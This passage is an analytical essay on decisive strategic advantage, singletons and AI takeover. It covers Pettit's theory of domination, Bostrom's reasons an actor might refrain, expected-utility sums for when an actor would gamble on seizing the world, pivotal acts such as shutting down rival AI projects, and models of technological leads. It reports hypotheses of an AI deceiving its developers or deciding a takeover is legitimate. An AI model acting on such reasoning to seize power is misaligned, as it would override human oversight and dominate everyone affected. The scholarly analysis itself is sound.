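Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully if they acted together. But even if two of them want to, they can't do it as a team unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. Finding out whether someone else wants to is risky, because a stranger who hears the suggestion may be horrified. Until they meet these conditions,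 they might become able to attack her, but they are not able to yet.

A team can meet the conditions without doing anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the others will help enforce it, so they dominate the newcomer even if nobody says a word. In a healthy democracy, people can expect support if they protest against a government that breaks the constitution, but not if they try to raise a mob against a random neighbor. The people can therefore have power over the state without having power over each individual.

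A possible coalition differs from a single actor because its members must coordinate, though the difference is not sharp. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters might find it so easy to team up that the slave has good reason to fear them. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will form a team, and say that domination has not begun. That is awkwardly close to what Carter and Kramer would say, and the slave might not notice much difference between this situation and domination. But the need to coordinate can't show that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage doesn't dominate others, because that actor can decide to act without finding a partner or agreeing on a plan.

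Some coalitions, such as an alliance with a joint command and standing war plans, are nearly single actors. They are more like the customers in the café than the strangers in the park. Simpson mentions a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defense minister and the head of the general staff to turn their keys at the same moment. None of them can launch alone, but they know one another's roles and have a procedure, so together they have the power to launch. An army and five AI companies that have never discussed a takeover don't have the power to carry one out together, even if their combined assets would be sufficient. Copies of one AI system might be more like the three key-holders, if each could predict what the others would do without asking.

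If Simpson is right, a restrained actor's character matters a great deal, because reliable self-restraint could leave others free. But his argument is about fellow citizens, who can usually find allies if some of their neighbors turn on them. It is harder to accept when applied to an actor that everyone else combined could not stop.

### Anticipated reactions

Domination in Pettit's sense might not change what anyone does, but in practice people anticipate how someone powerful would respond and adjust their conduct. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist writing in the 1930s, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Power can therefore have large effects even when its holder gives no orders. For example, a legislator may drop a bill because they expect the president to veto it, and the president may never hear of the bill.

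Unused power is hard to study because there is so little to see. Lukes describes critics who said that if B does nothing because B expects A to react badly, nothing has occurred, and nobody can verify a "non-event". The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that keeping an issue out of politics involves decisions that researchers can observe. That is plausible when the powerful control the agenda, but when weaker parties silence themselves, the evidence would have to come from them, such as plans that a government drew up and then abandoned.

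The rule applies to what Pimpale calls public capabilities and not to covert ones, because nobody can anticipate the reactions of a power they don't know about. Pimpale thinks that usually only states can have public capabilities, whereas companies and other groups can have covert ones. Covert capabilities tend to do more harm, because their holders benefit from them only by using them.

An actor that has a secret capability to take over the world, and doesn't use it, has no effect on how others behave, but it still dominates them on Pettit's definition. Announcing the capability might end the domination, because others would then do what they could to neutralize it. If the capability is public, an actor that holds back both dominates and influences others, whether or not it wants to.

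People can also defer to a power that does not exist. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". If governments wrongly believed that a company could disable their armies, the company could make credible threats, which already count as interference. It would have real power over them until somebody called its bluff, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

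A country can come close to ruling others simply because they anticipate how it would react. Suppose every other government gives up advanced AI research because it expects the leading country to object, though the leader has said nothing. If the leader would have stopped them, it is enforcing a rule that protects its lead, which is enough for a singleton on the reading that requires only standing enforcement. If it would have let them continue, they are obeying a rule that nobody made. They could find out which is true by restarting the research, but they may not want to take the risk.

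### Domination without rule

Pettit writes that when a worker speaks with the employer's indulgence, the employer's will is "ultimately in charge". That sounds rather like the highest-level agency in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If every government can act only with the leader's permission, perhaps the leader is already making the highest-level decisions.

But this kind of permission does not require the leader to decide anything about the matter in hand. The employer may have no opinion about the election, and the gentle giant has none about the neighbors' taxes. Two of the neighbors could go to war, or race each other to build a dangerous weapon, and the giant might not intervene. A singleton could solve such problems by deciding for everyone, but being dominated by the same giant does not help the neighbors solve them. A restrained actor can therefore dominate every government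 on Earth while those governments go on making the world's highest-level decisions.

A singleton might not dominate anyone. Republicans don't object to interference that people control. In one of Simpson's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make them promise to return it only on a day's notice. The friend then interferes with your drinking, but on your terms. An elected world government could interfere with everyone through taxes and laws and still pass Pettit's test for states. The test is whether people who lose out, say because the government builds a prison near their homes, have good reason to think this was just tough luck and not necessarily the work of a hostile will.

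### Which checks would change the verdict

A promise of restraint would not end the domination if the actor could break it at will. Disapproval would do little to end it either. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace may be enough to keep the powerful from using some of their powers. Simpson answers that disapproval prevents some theft but far from all of it, and even less murder, so somebody has to back the norm with real penalties. Nobody could impose penalties on an actor that could defeat everyone.

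The checks that Pettit recommends for states are harder to ignore: a constitution that the people uphold, independent courts, elections, and the freedom to contest what the government does. But they are difficult to apply to an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. If other countries could enforce a check on the actor by force, it could not overpower them, so the check would end its domination by removing its advantage.

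If an actor keeps its advantage, any check on it has to come from within. A country's law might forbid its government to attack without the consent of a legislature and a court, and its citizens might be ready to resist if the government tried. This could protect the citizens well, but foreigners would still depend on institutions in which they had no say, much as the American colonists did. Lovett and Pettit report that republicans disagree about such cases. Some think the person at risk must exercise the control, at least indirectly, while others think suitable laws, or people who take that person's side, can be enough.

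On the stricter view, foreigners would need a share in the control. Their governments might, for example, hold some of the keys needed to use the decisive weapons. No single country could then take over the world. The key-holders might still be able to do so together, so a country without a key would be under the power of several countries instead of one.

Republicans also accept an internal check if it makes the agent unable to act. Pettit's example, which Simpson reports, is a phobia. Someone with a phobia can't do the feared thing at will, whereas someone who avoids it on principle still can. An AI that was incapable of attacking, whoever gave the order, would be like the person with the phobia. This is roughly what Patell and Guest hope for from foreclosure guarantees. An AI that merely preferred not to attack would be another kindly master. Foreign governments would need some way to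 tell which kind they faced.

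## Why an actor with the advantage might use it, use it once or refrain

Bostrom's 2014 book lists reasons why a human organization that could take over the world might not do so. Its members may have limited wants, and they may not always choose the action with the best expected result. They may be unsure what would happen after a takeover, or unable to trust one another. The drawbacks of a takeover could also be too great.

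Bostrom argues that each of these restraints might be weaker or missing in a superintelligent AI. He gives no probability, concluding only that a future power with superintelligence is more likely to use a large enough advantage to form a singleton. That power could be the AI itself or a government that controls one, and some of the restraints would weaken for the government too.

### How much the actor wants

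Bostrom observes that a person will not usually bet all her money on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. For people and governments, most resources have diminishing returns, so the second million is worth less than the first. But both bets only break even on average, so even a slight dislike of risk is enough reason to refuse them, while a takeover might offer better odds.

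Suppose an actor controls 40 per cent of the world's resources and could try to seize the rest. If it tries, it has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with everything and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Decision theorists describe what an actor wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The actor compares the probability-weighted average of these numbers if it tries with the average if it doesn't.

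If utility equals the share of resources, holding back is worth 0.40 and the gamble is worth 0.60, so the actor accepts. If utility is the square root of the share, holding back is worth about 0.63. The gamble is still worth 0.60, because the square root of one is one, so this actor declines.

Whether an actor uses the advantage also depends on how much it has to lose. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each kind of actor would gamble.

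| Share of the world already held | Utility equals the share | Utility equals the square root of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

A small company might therefore accept odds that a superpower with the same attitude to risk would refuse. An AI that owned nothing and expected its developers to shut it down would have even less to lose.

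Bostrom says that AIs need not have diminishing returns to resources. In the discussion under Grace's reading guide, a commenter called Larks applied this to the American nuclear monopoly. Larks argued that the United States would probably have turned down a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of world hegemony and a 50 per cent chance of destruction, but that an AI might have accepted it if it didn't mind risk and cared about all the resources it could eventually reach in space.

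An AI could be indifferent to risk, but it doesn't have to be, and developers could try to build one with diminishing returns. That might not help much, because a dislike of risk restrains an actor only when acting is risky. A decisive strategic advantage is by definition enough to take over the world, so an actor that knows it has one faces much better odds than 60 per cent. At 95 per cent, even the cautious actor with 40 per cent of the world would gamble. A dislike of risk therefore mainly restrains actors who aren't sure that their advantage is decisive.

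Modest wants don't guarantee restraint either. Suppose an AI wants only to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees. It gains nothing from a second greenhouse, and its utility is bounded, meaning it can't rise above a certain level however much the AI owns. But someone might cut off the electricity, so if the AI could disarm everyone without any downside, doing so would make the greenhouse slightly safer. A country that doesn't want to govern its neighbors could reason the same way about its own safety.

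### Rules, roles and doubt

Some decision-makers don't try to maximize anything. Bostrom mentions "satisficing", which means accepting any outcome that is good enough, and "deontological" constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever their results. He adds that people often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role. For example, a general who sees herself as a servant of an elected government may never consider whether she would gain from a coup.

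Satisficing is the weakest of these restraints. A government content with things as they are has no need to take over the world, but satisficing does not rule this out, since ruling the world might also be good enough. A prohibition is a firmer restraint if the actor keeps to it when the stakes are very high.

Bostrom wrote that artificial agents need not have any of these traits, but at least one developer has since tried to build them in. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI, Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic itself makes the request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This instruction gives Claude both a constraint and a role. However, it shows only what Anthropic wants Claude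 to be like, which is weaker evidence than how Claude would behave if it could take over. The word "illegitimate" also leaves room for judgment, since an AI might decide that seizing power to prevent a catastrophe was legitimate.

An actor may also refrain because it is unsure of the consequences. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, even when they overthrow the old order. Bostrom thinks such uncertainty tends to deter people from acts that are irreversible, break norms and have no precedent. A superintelligence might see the situation more clearly and so hesitate less.

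A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage might use it, but understanding its situation clearly could also give it reasons to refrain. It could work out that its advantage was smaller than it looked, or that the world after a takeover would be worse by its own standards. It would also lack some of the relevant facts, since nobody has ever taken over the world and rivals hide their weapons.

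A government could benefit from the AI's clearer view by asking it for advice, but only if the government trusted the answer. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) warns that an AI that carries out or even recommends a large intervention might be deceptive or have aims that people don't understand. Asking for advice might leave a careful government with more doubts than before.

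### The conspiracy of one hundred

The next restraint Bostrom describes is that conspirators have reason to fear each other. Suppose a hundred people are able to seize power. Sixty of them could do it and shut out the other forty. But then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Nobody knows at the start who would end up holding power. Each of the hundred may therefore prefer to uphold the existing rules, which protect everyone.

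People who can foresee the purges may be able to work out where they would stop. Suppose all the members are equally strong and any majority can expel the rest. Each member would like to share power with fewer people but cares most about staying in. Two people are safe, because neither is a majority. Three are not, because two of them can expel the third and then be safe. Four are safe, because expelling one would leave three, and one of those three would be next. By the same reasoning, groups of eight, sixteen, thirty-two and sixty-four are safe. Sixty-four of the original hundred could therefore expel the other thirty-six and stop.

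In this simple model, fear of unraveling determines the size of the group that replaces the existing rules, but it doesn't protect those rules. Real conspirators differ in strength and can't be sure how the others will reason, which makes the stopping point hard to predict and brings back much of the fear that Bostrom describes.

Dictators face this problem throughout their rule. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey research on how non-democratic regimes survive. Threats from inside the regime include palace coups and the breakdown of the coalition that supports the ruler. Rulers often respond by filling jobs that require competence with people chosen for their loyalty, which makes the ruler safer but the officials worse.

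Bostrom says that the problem would not arise for an AI that is a single unified agent. That seems right, though even a unified AI could lose control, much as a conspirator does, if it designed a cleverer version of itself and got the new version's aims slightly wrong.

Obedient AI could also remove most of this restraint from human groups. Conspirators need accomplices because a takeover requires soldiers, engineers and officials. Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its atom bombs, a small group of the people involved would have struggled to do so. If AI systems did all the work and obeyed one person, that person would need no accomplices and would no longer have to choose between loyal officials and competent ones.

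Before that could happen, somebody would have to settle whose orders the AI follows. The executives, engineers and officials involved would have the same reasons to distrust each other as the hundred conspirators. They might insist that several of them approve any important order. That could work well, unless one of them had secretly trained the AI to obey only that person.

An AI that refused to help with a power grab would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, and Claude's constitution instructs Claude to refuse for this reason. Refusal could stop a conspirator who has to use the model as it is, but perhaps not one who can retrain it.

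### A button that disarms everyone

For an American government in the late 1940s, the cost of trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would have been, in Bostrom's words, "almost unthinkably large". He contrasts this with a nation so far ahead in technology that it could disarm every other nation by pressing a button, without killing or injuring anyone and with almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. He thinks a first strike would then be much more tempting.

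Only a ruthless leader would take over the world by starting a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, but a kind leader might press a button that did it harmlessly, in order to end war. So if governments have refrained from conquest mainly because of the bloodshed, we can infer little from their past restraint about whether they would press the button.

Pressing the button once would not create a singleton. The other countries would still have governments and factories, and they could begin to rearm immediately. To stop them, the leader would have to press the button again or threaten to, and a lasting threat against anyone who rearms is a rule that binds everybody. Such a rule would be easy to enforce for the same reason that the first strike was easy. Governing people's daily lives would still be hard, but the leader might not want to do that.

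Bostrom also imagines technology that would let the leader persuade other countries instead of disarming them. An extremely effective advertising campaign for global unity would convince most people in those countries, and they would lay down their weapons voluntarily. If the aim were to benefit everyone, for instance by creating a fair and representative world government, Bostrom isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

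Pettit would object to the campaign if it deceived people, because he counts deception as interference. A campaign that told only the truth is harder to object to. But if it was so persuasive that almost nobody could resist it, it is doubtful that people agreed voluntarily. The resulting government might still pass Pettit's test for states if its citizens really controlled it and could later vote to dissolve it.

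A human government that had obedient AI and could easily disarm its rivals would have fewer practical reasons to hold back. Whether it held back would depend mostly on what its members wanted and what they thought they were allowed to do.

### Using the advantage once

An actor might use its power for one purpose and then stop. Writers on AI often call this a "pivotal act", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the definition appeared on the website Arbital in 2015, but the post's author heard nobody discuss the term until 2020. It spread quickly after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, released conversations about AI in 2021. Most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition.

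Arbital's *Pivotal act* restricts the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict because almost any useful project might help the future a little. The page compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very good but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either.

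A pivotal act can be carried out without force. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They could do a century of thinking in under four days, which might be enough to work out how to build a superintelligence safely before anyone else built a dangerous one. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a singleton, but Arbital lists it as only a borderline case of a pivotal act because, despite its great power, it might not settle how things turn out.

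Most of the argument has been about a more aggressive act, using advanced AI to shut down every other AI project. Yudkowsky's shorthand for this is "burn all GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). He thinks nothing gentle would work. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes him as saying that it takes a lot of power to prevent anyone else from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with general abilities roughly equal to a human's, and that nothing powerful enough to do so is safe merely because it is weak. Yudkowsky wrote under the essay that he chose the example to be frank about how scary such acts are.

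Critch reports hearing the same argument for shutdown from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would say that "the world", not "the group", lets the projects continue. He rejects the third because it assumes the group has to act alone. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to neutral, influential people who had not believed they were possible, and those people could then help with regulation.

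That would be a much better way to stop dangerous projects if it worked, but outsiders would have to become convinced early enough and then regulate projects in every country that has them. Yudkowsky's plan needs less cooperation but far more powerful technology. A commenter on Critch's essay described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability, where a group with unlimited ability of one kind would need none of the other. Any realistic plan would need some of both.

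Critch also thinks the intention itself does harm, years before anyone could carry it out. A company that plans to break into its competitors' computers or wreck their hardware has to hire people who are willing to do that. These people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the company grew they would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. In the second essay, Critch adds that a chief executive might wonder whether such an employee would leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AI against the company. Former staff would also spread word of the plan, and rivals would fear for their physical safety, take more risks and race harder to be first.

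Bostrom doesn't list these drawbacks, which would apply to a planned takeover as well as to a shutdown. They would be much smaller for an actor that had no plan and decided to act only once it had the power. Critch's argument is therefore a good reason not to plan a pivotal act, but a weaker reason not to carry one out if the chance arises unexpectedly. Against an unplanned act, he relies more on the danger that the intervention itself would go wrong.

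Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies doing the planning.

### How long one act lasts

Burning every GPU would not destroy the knowledge needed to make more. Manufacturers could rebuild, use other kinds of processor or design chips that the weapon would not detect. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the chips, when every government on Earth would consider it an enemy. Unless the team surrendered, it would have to keep defending itself against those governments and keep stopping new chips from being made, so the single act would become a permanent policy.

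The effects of some acts could last without enforcement. If the fifty fast researchers found a safe way to build superintelligence and published it, others could keep using it without any further action from the researchers. The same might be true of a defense that every country could copy, because people would want to keep both. A ban, however, has to be enforced for as long as some people want back what it took away.

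Bostrom notes that enforcing a ban on unauthorized work is harder than tracking the leading project. Tracking the leader only requires watching the few projects with the most resources, but a ban also has to cover the many small projects that can make at least some progress. As the cost of building a given AI falls, the enforcer would have to watch smaller and smaller groups.

Critch hopes to avoid a single enforcer. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he describes an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it. He thinks a process would be safer, because it could happen piece by piece and would not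 keep alarming everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Sharing the work among several institutions might make the system less frightening to create, but somebody would still need the authority to fire a pulse at a country that objected.

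If the participating states could jointly enforce the system against any objector, they might together be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even though none of them ever had a decisive strategic advantage. If each state could instead switch off the part of the system on its own territory, there would be no singleton, and the ban would end once any state did so.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he doesn't expect a human group to take over the world. He suggests that a project that had successfully aligned its AI might choose not to, even if it could, and instead use its capabilities to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

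This would give the ban a legitimacy that a company acting alone would lack. But the project would supply the force, so who is in charge depends on whether the project could refuse an order. Suppose the United Nations decided to ban the project itself. If the project had to obey, the United Nations would have become the highest authority on the matter. If the project could ignore the decision, it would still be in charge, and the United Nations could enforce only the rules that the project was willing to support.

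Either way, somebody would permanently enforce a rule that protects their lead. That would make them a singleton on the enforcement reading but not on the strictest one. In a comment on Grace's guide, diegocaleiro proposed that a singleton could be a specialist, able only to prevent abrupt changes in the course of evolution. Christiano answered that a singleton so limited would not be very important, and that he wasn't sure what it would mean.

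His puzzlement seems justified when the limit is on what the enforcer can do. To stop every unauthorized AI project, an enforcer must be able to find one in any country and overcome any government that protects it. An enforcer that can do this can also enforce a great many other rules, even if it aims to enforce only one. It would also have to interpret the rule by deciding what counts as an AI project, how many chips a university may own and who gets authorization, and these decisions could affect most of the economy.

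### The closing window

If rivals are catching up, an actor that refrains now may not get another chance to use its advantage. The discussion so far has assumed that the actor can reconsider every year.

In the earlier example, the cautious actor with 40 per cent of the world's resources preferred to keep them, by 0.63 to 0.60. This assumed that it could keep them. If there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that a rival will later take everything it has, the value of holding back falls below 0.60 and the actor gambles. It also gambles if it expects its share to shrink to less than 36 per cent. A fairly small worry about the future can therefore reverse the decision, even though the actor's wants and attitude to risk haven't changed.

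Waiting may also let the actor learn more or find an easier method. An actor can wait while its lead is growing, but if the lead is shrinking, it has to weigh what it might learn against the advantage it might lose. Kokotajlo imagines a project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months because of spying, sales and leaks. Its staff might feel that they had to decide within weeks. Critch expects similar pressure in any team that has prepared for a pivotal act. Its members would want to "finally make a difference" before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, and might do something rash.

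A larger advantage makes a takeover easier and more certain, which is a reason to act, but it also makes the lead last longer, which is a reason to wait. An actor with a narrow, temporary advantage might therefore be more dangerous in the short run than one that is centuries ahead. An actor can also lose its chance for reasons unrelated to rivals. For example, a president whose term ends in January may not trust the next president with the same power.

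An actor that used its advantage only to shut down other projects would keep that advantage for longer, which makes this limited use attractive to actors with very different aims. A cautious project might do it to gain time for safety research, and an ambitious one to take over later without having to rush. Other countries would see the same act in both cases, so they would have reason to resist the cautious project as hard as the ambitious one, perhaps by sabotaging it before it could act.

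Stopping every rival might not relieve the pressure inside the winning group. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a scenario with very favorable assumptions. A group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence build a limited AI, which uploads them as software and permanently removes any threat from other projects. They have unlimited time to think, but a majority can vote to launch a much more powerful AI that will reshape the world, or to take away some members' votes.

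The most recently enhanced members then realize that the process has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and disenfranchise them, so they have to get the powerful AI launched soon if they want any say in its design. They are also the cleverest members of the group and perhaps the most persuasive, so they may talk the others into launching a design that nobody has checked properly.

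The argument also applies without enhanced humans. The same essay considers an ordinary population that can launch such an AI only with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. If 70 per cent favor a particular design but their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will lose the two-thirds majority in a little over three years. They might vote to launch before then, even if everyone agreed that another decade of study would be safer.

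## Models of technological leads under a gradual takeoff

How an actor would use a decisive strategic advantage matters only if somebody can get one, which is easiest to imagine in a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasts months or years, several projects will be improving their AI at the same time. The leader then needs a lead long enough to be decisive, and has to keep it while everyone else speeds up too.

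### Bostrom's head start

In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. After nine months, the leader's AI reaches what he calls the crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts its takeoff | Six months from starting |
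| 6 | Halfway | Starts its takeoff |
| 9 | Crossover point | Three months in |
| 12 | Superintelligence | Six months in |
| 15 | | Crossover point |
| 18 | | Superintelligence |

The leader's three-month margin depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff's last stage, which here is three months. If the lead is longer than that, the follower has not reached the crossover point when the leader finishes. With a two-month lead, the follower would have passed that point a month earlier.

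Bostrom cares about the crossover point because he expects progress to be explosive afterwards. He models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In one illustration the difficulty falls as the AI gets better, and a constant outside effort doubles its capability every 18 months. From the crossover point on, the AI adds an effort equal to its own capability:

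dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Here, *I* is the AI's capability and *c* is the outside effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and within 17.9 months the AI is a thousand times as capable.

Suppose two projects follow this curve six months apart. When the leader reaches the crossover point, it is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. Seventeen months later it is about eight times as capable, and less than a month after that almost seventy times, though the follower is still six months behind. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, so the last figure shows only that the gap becomes very large before physical limits apply. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap widening when the first one gets over the top and accelerates down the other side.

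The example assumes that the follower, like the leader, needs nine months to reach the crossover point. Grace pointed out that before that point most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If public progress cut the follower's time to six months, it would reach the crossover point just as the leader finished, and the three-month margin would be gone.

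Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to find out how long leads usually are. His figures are very approximate.

| Technology | First | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
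| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

In past technology races, the gap between the leader and the laggard was longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so Bostrom concluded that in a takeoff of moderate speed, one project could take off alone or several could do so at once. Spying, published research and knowing that the technology was possible often helped the laggard catch up. Leads used to last much longer. For example, China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years.

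AI may be more like mathematics than rocketry, because a new idea doesn't require a new factory. Cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Britain led by several years, but its rivals could not have measured this lead because they did not know about it.

Bostrom thinks copying may help followers less once they are far behind. A laboratory that is years behind may not understand what the leader is doing well enough to copy it, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. Even a rival that watches the leader closely could need many months to switch to a better approach. Larks, a commenter on Grace's reading guide, doubted this because a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another commenter,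 DanielFilan, answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers.

### How small groups lose their lead

Christiano objected in 2014 that even a 10,000-fold gain in productivity would leave a billion-dollar team with a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

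Christiano also argued that the team would not stay ahead, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group usually earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself. War weakens this incentive, since a sale might arm the enemy, but it also gives allies reason to share technology with each other. Christiano expected allies to keep combining until at most a handful of factions were left.

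He said a surprising change could overturn this. For example, if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely.

The billion-dollar figure is now out of date. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. A project with $50 billion would need only a 200-fold gain to do as much work as Christiano's team. That gain is still enormous, and such a project would be much too conspicuous to surprise anyone. But the objection is weaker against the largest companies than against the small team Christiano had in mind, and weaker still against a large country.

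### Thirty years ahead

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of the future, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo proposed rating countries and alliances by their ability to wage war, using the Elo system from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins about nine times in ten. He guessed that Germany was about 400 points above Poland in 1939. In 1941 the Axis powers were perhaps 300 points below the rest of the world combined, so they were likely but not certain to lose.

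The ratings also allow comparisons across time. Kokotajlo guessed that the whole of 1939 Germany, moved back to 1910, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight against planes thirty years older, only ammunition would limit the newer planes.

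If thirty years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, then three years should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and under four months when it is a hundred times faster. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner similarly thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi ones.

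The first step is plausible for battles. But the ratings are guesses, as Kokotajlo more or less admits when he says he is no historian, and they measure who wins a war, not who can govern afterwards. They also replace Bostrom's threshold with a matter of degree. A lead of 400 points gives a 91 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 800 gives 99 per cent, with no natural point in between at which the advantage becomes "sufficient" in his sense.

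Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get so far ahead without doing more research than everyone else combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. It can use everything that anyone has published, plus its own hoard. Suppose the world has published 1,000 discoveries, the leader has hoarded 100, and the runner-up has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 discoveries, even though others made most of them, and the runner-up can use 1,010. If having more discoveries also makes research faster, the gap will grow.

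A hoard is useful only if it stays secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more common because AI was improving that much faster, since spies would still have to get hired and promoted. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but it was trying to hide the methods of a whole economy for decades, while a company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

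The leader also needs money. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money. But if the whole economy were growing very fast, a project that sold nothing could soon be poor compared with those that did, and so could its backers. To avoid this, a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as search engines do, and a government can tax the growing economy to fund a secret project.

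In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and a one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But he started with a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, which would make six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead would be equivalent to thirty years or more only if progress was at least 60 times as fast. His range of 15 to 150 years requires a takeoff about three times as fast as the one he started with.

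Other projects could also unite against the leader and refuse to share their discoveries with it. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition is just another project, so one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The second reply is weaker than it seems, because if most of the world's researchers had to combine to overtake the leader, their coalition might be the strongest project on Earth, but perhaps nobody in it could direct it to conquer anyone. Kokotajlo recognized this difficulty and asked whether the entire world economy counts as a project with a decisive strategic advantage today. He felt that this description fit the economy much less accurately than a broad AI coalition, since almost everyone belongs to the economy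 but only a few people would control the coalition.

Kokotajlo concludes only that the leader could take over "if it chooses to". He set aside the question of whether it would.

### Ideas and clock time

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a mistake he thought none of his critics had caught. He explained it in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two measures of a lead. An ideas lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the runner-up lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the runner-up would need to reach the leader's present position.

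If everyone makes 10 discoveries a year, a three-year lead is 30 discoveries. If the pace then rises to 100 a year, the runner-up can make those 30 discoveries in 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 300 discoveries.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if both projects rely entirely on their own hoards. Bostrom's two projects likewise stay six months apart while their capabilities diverge.

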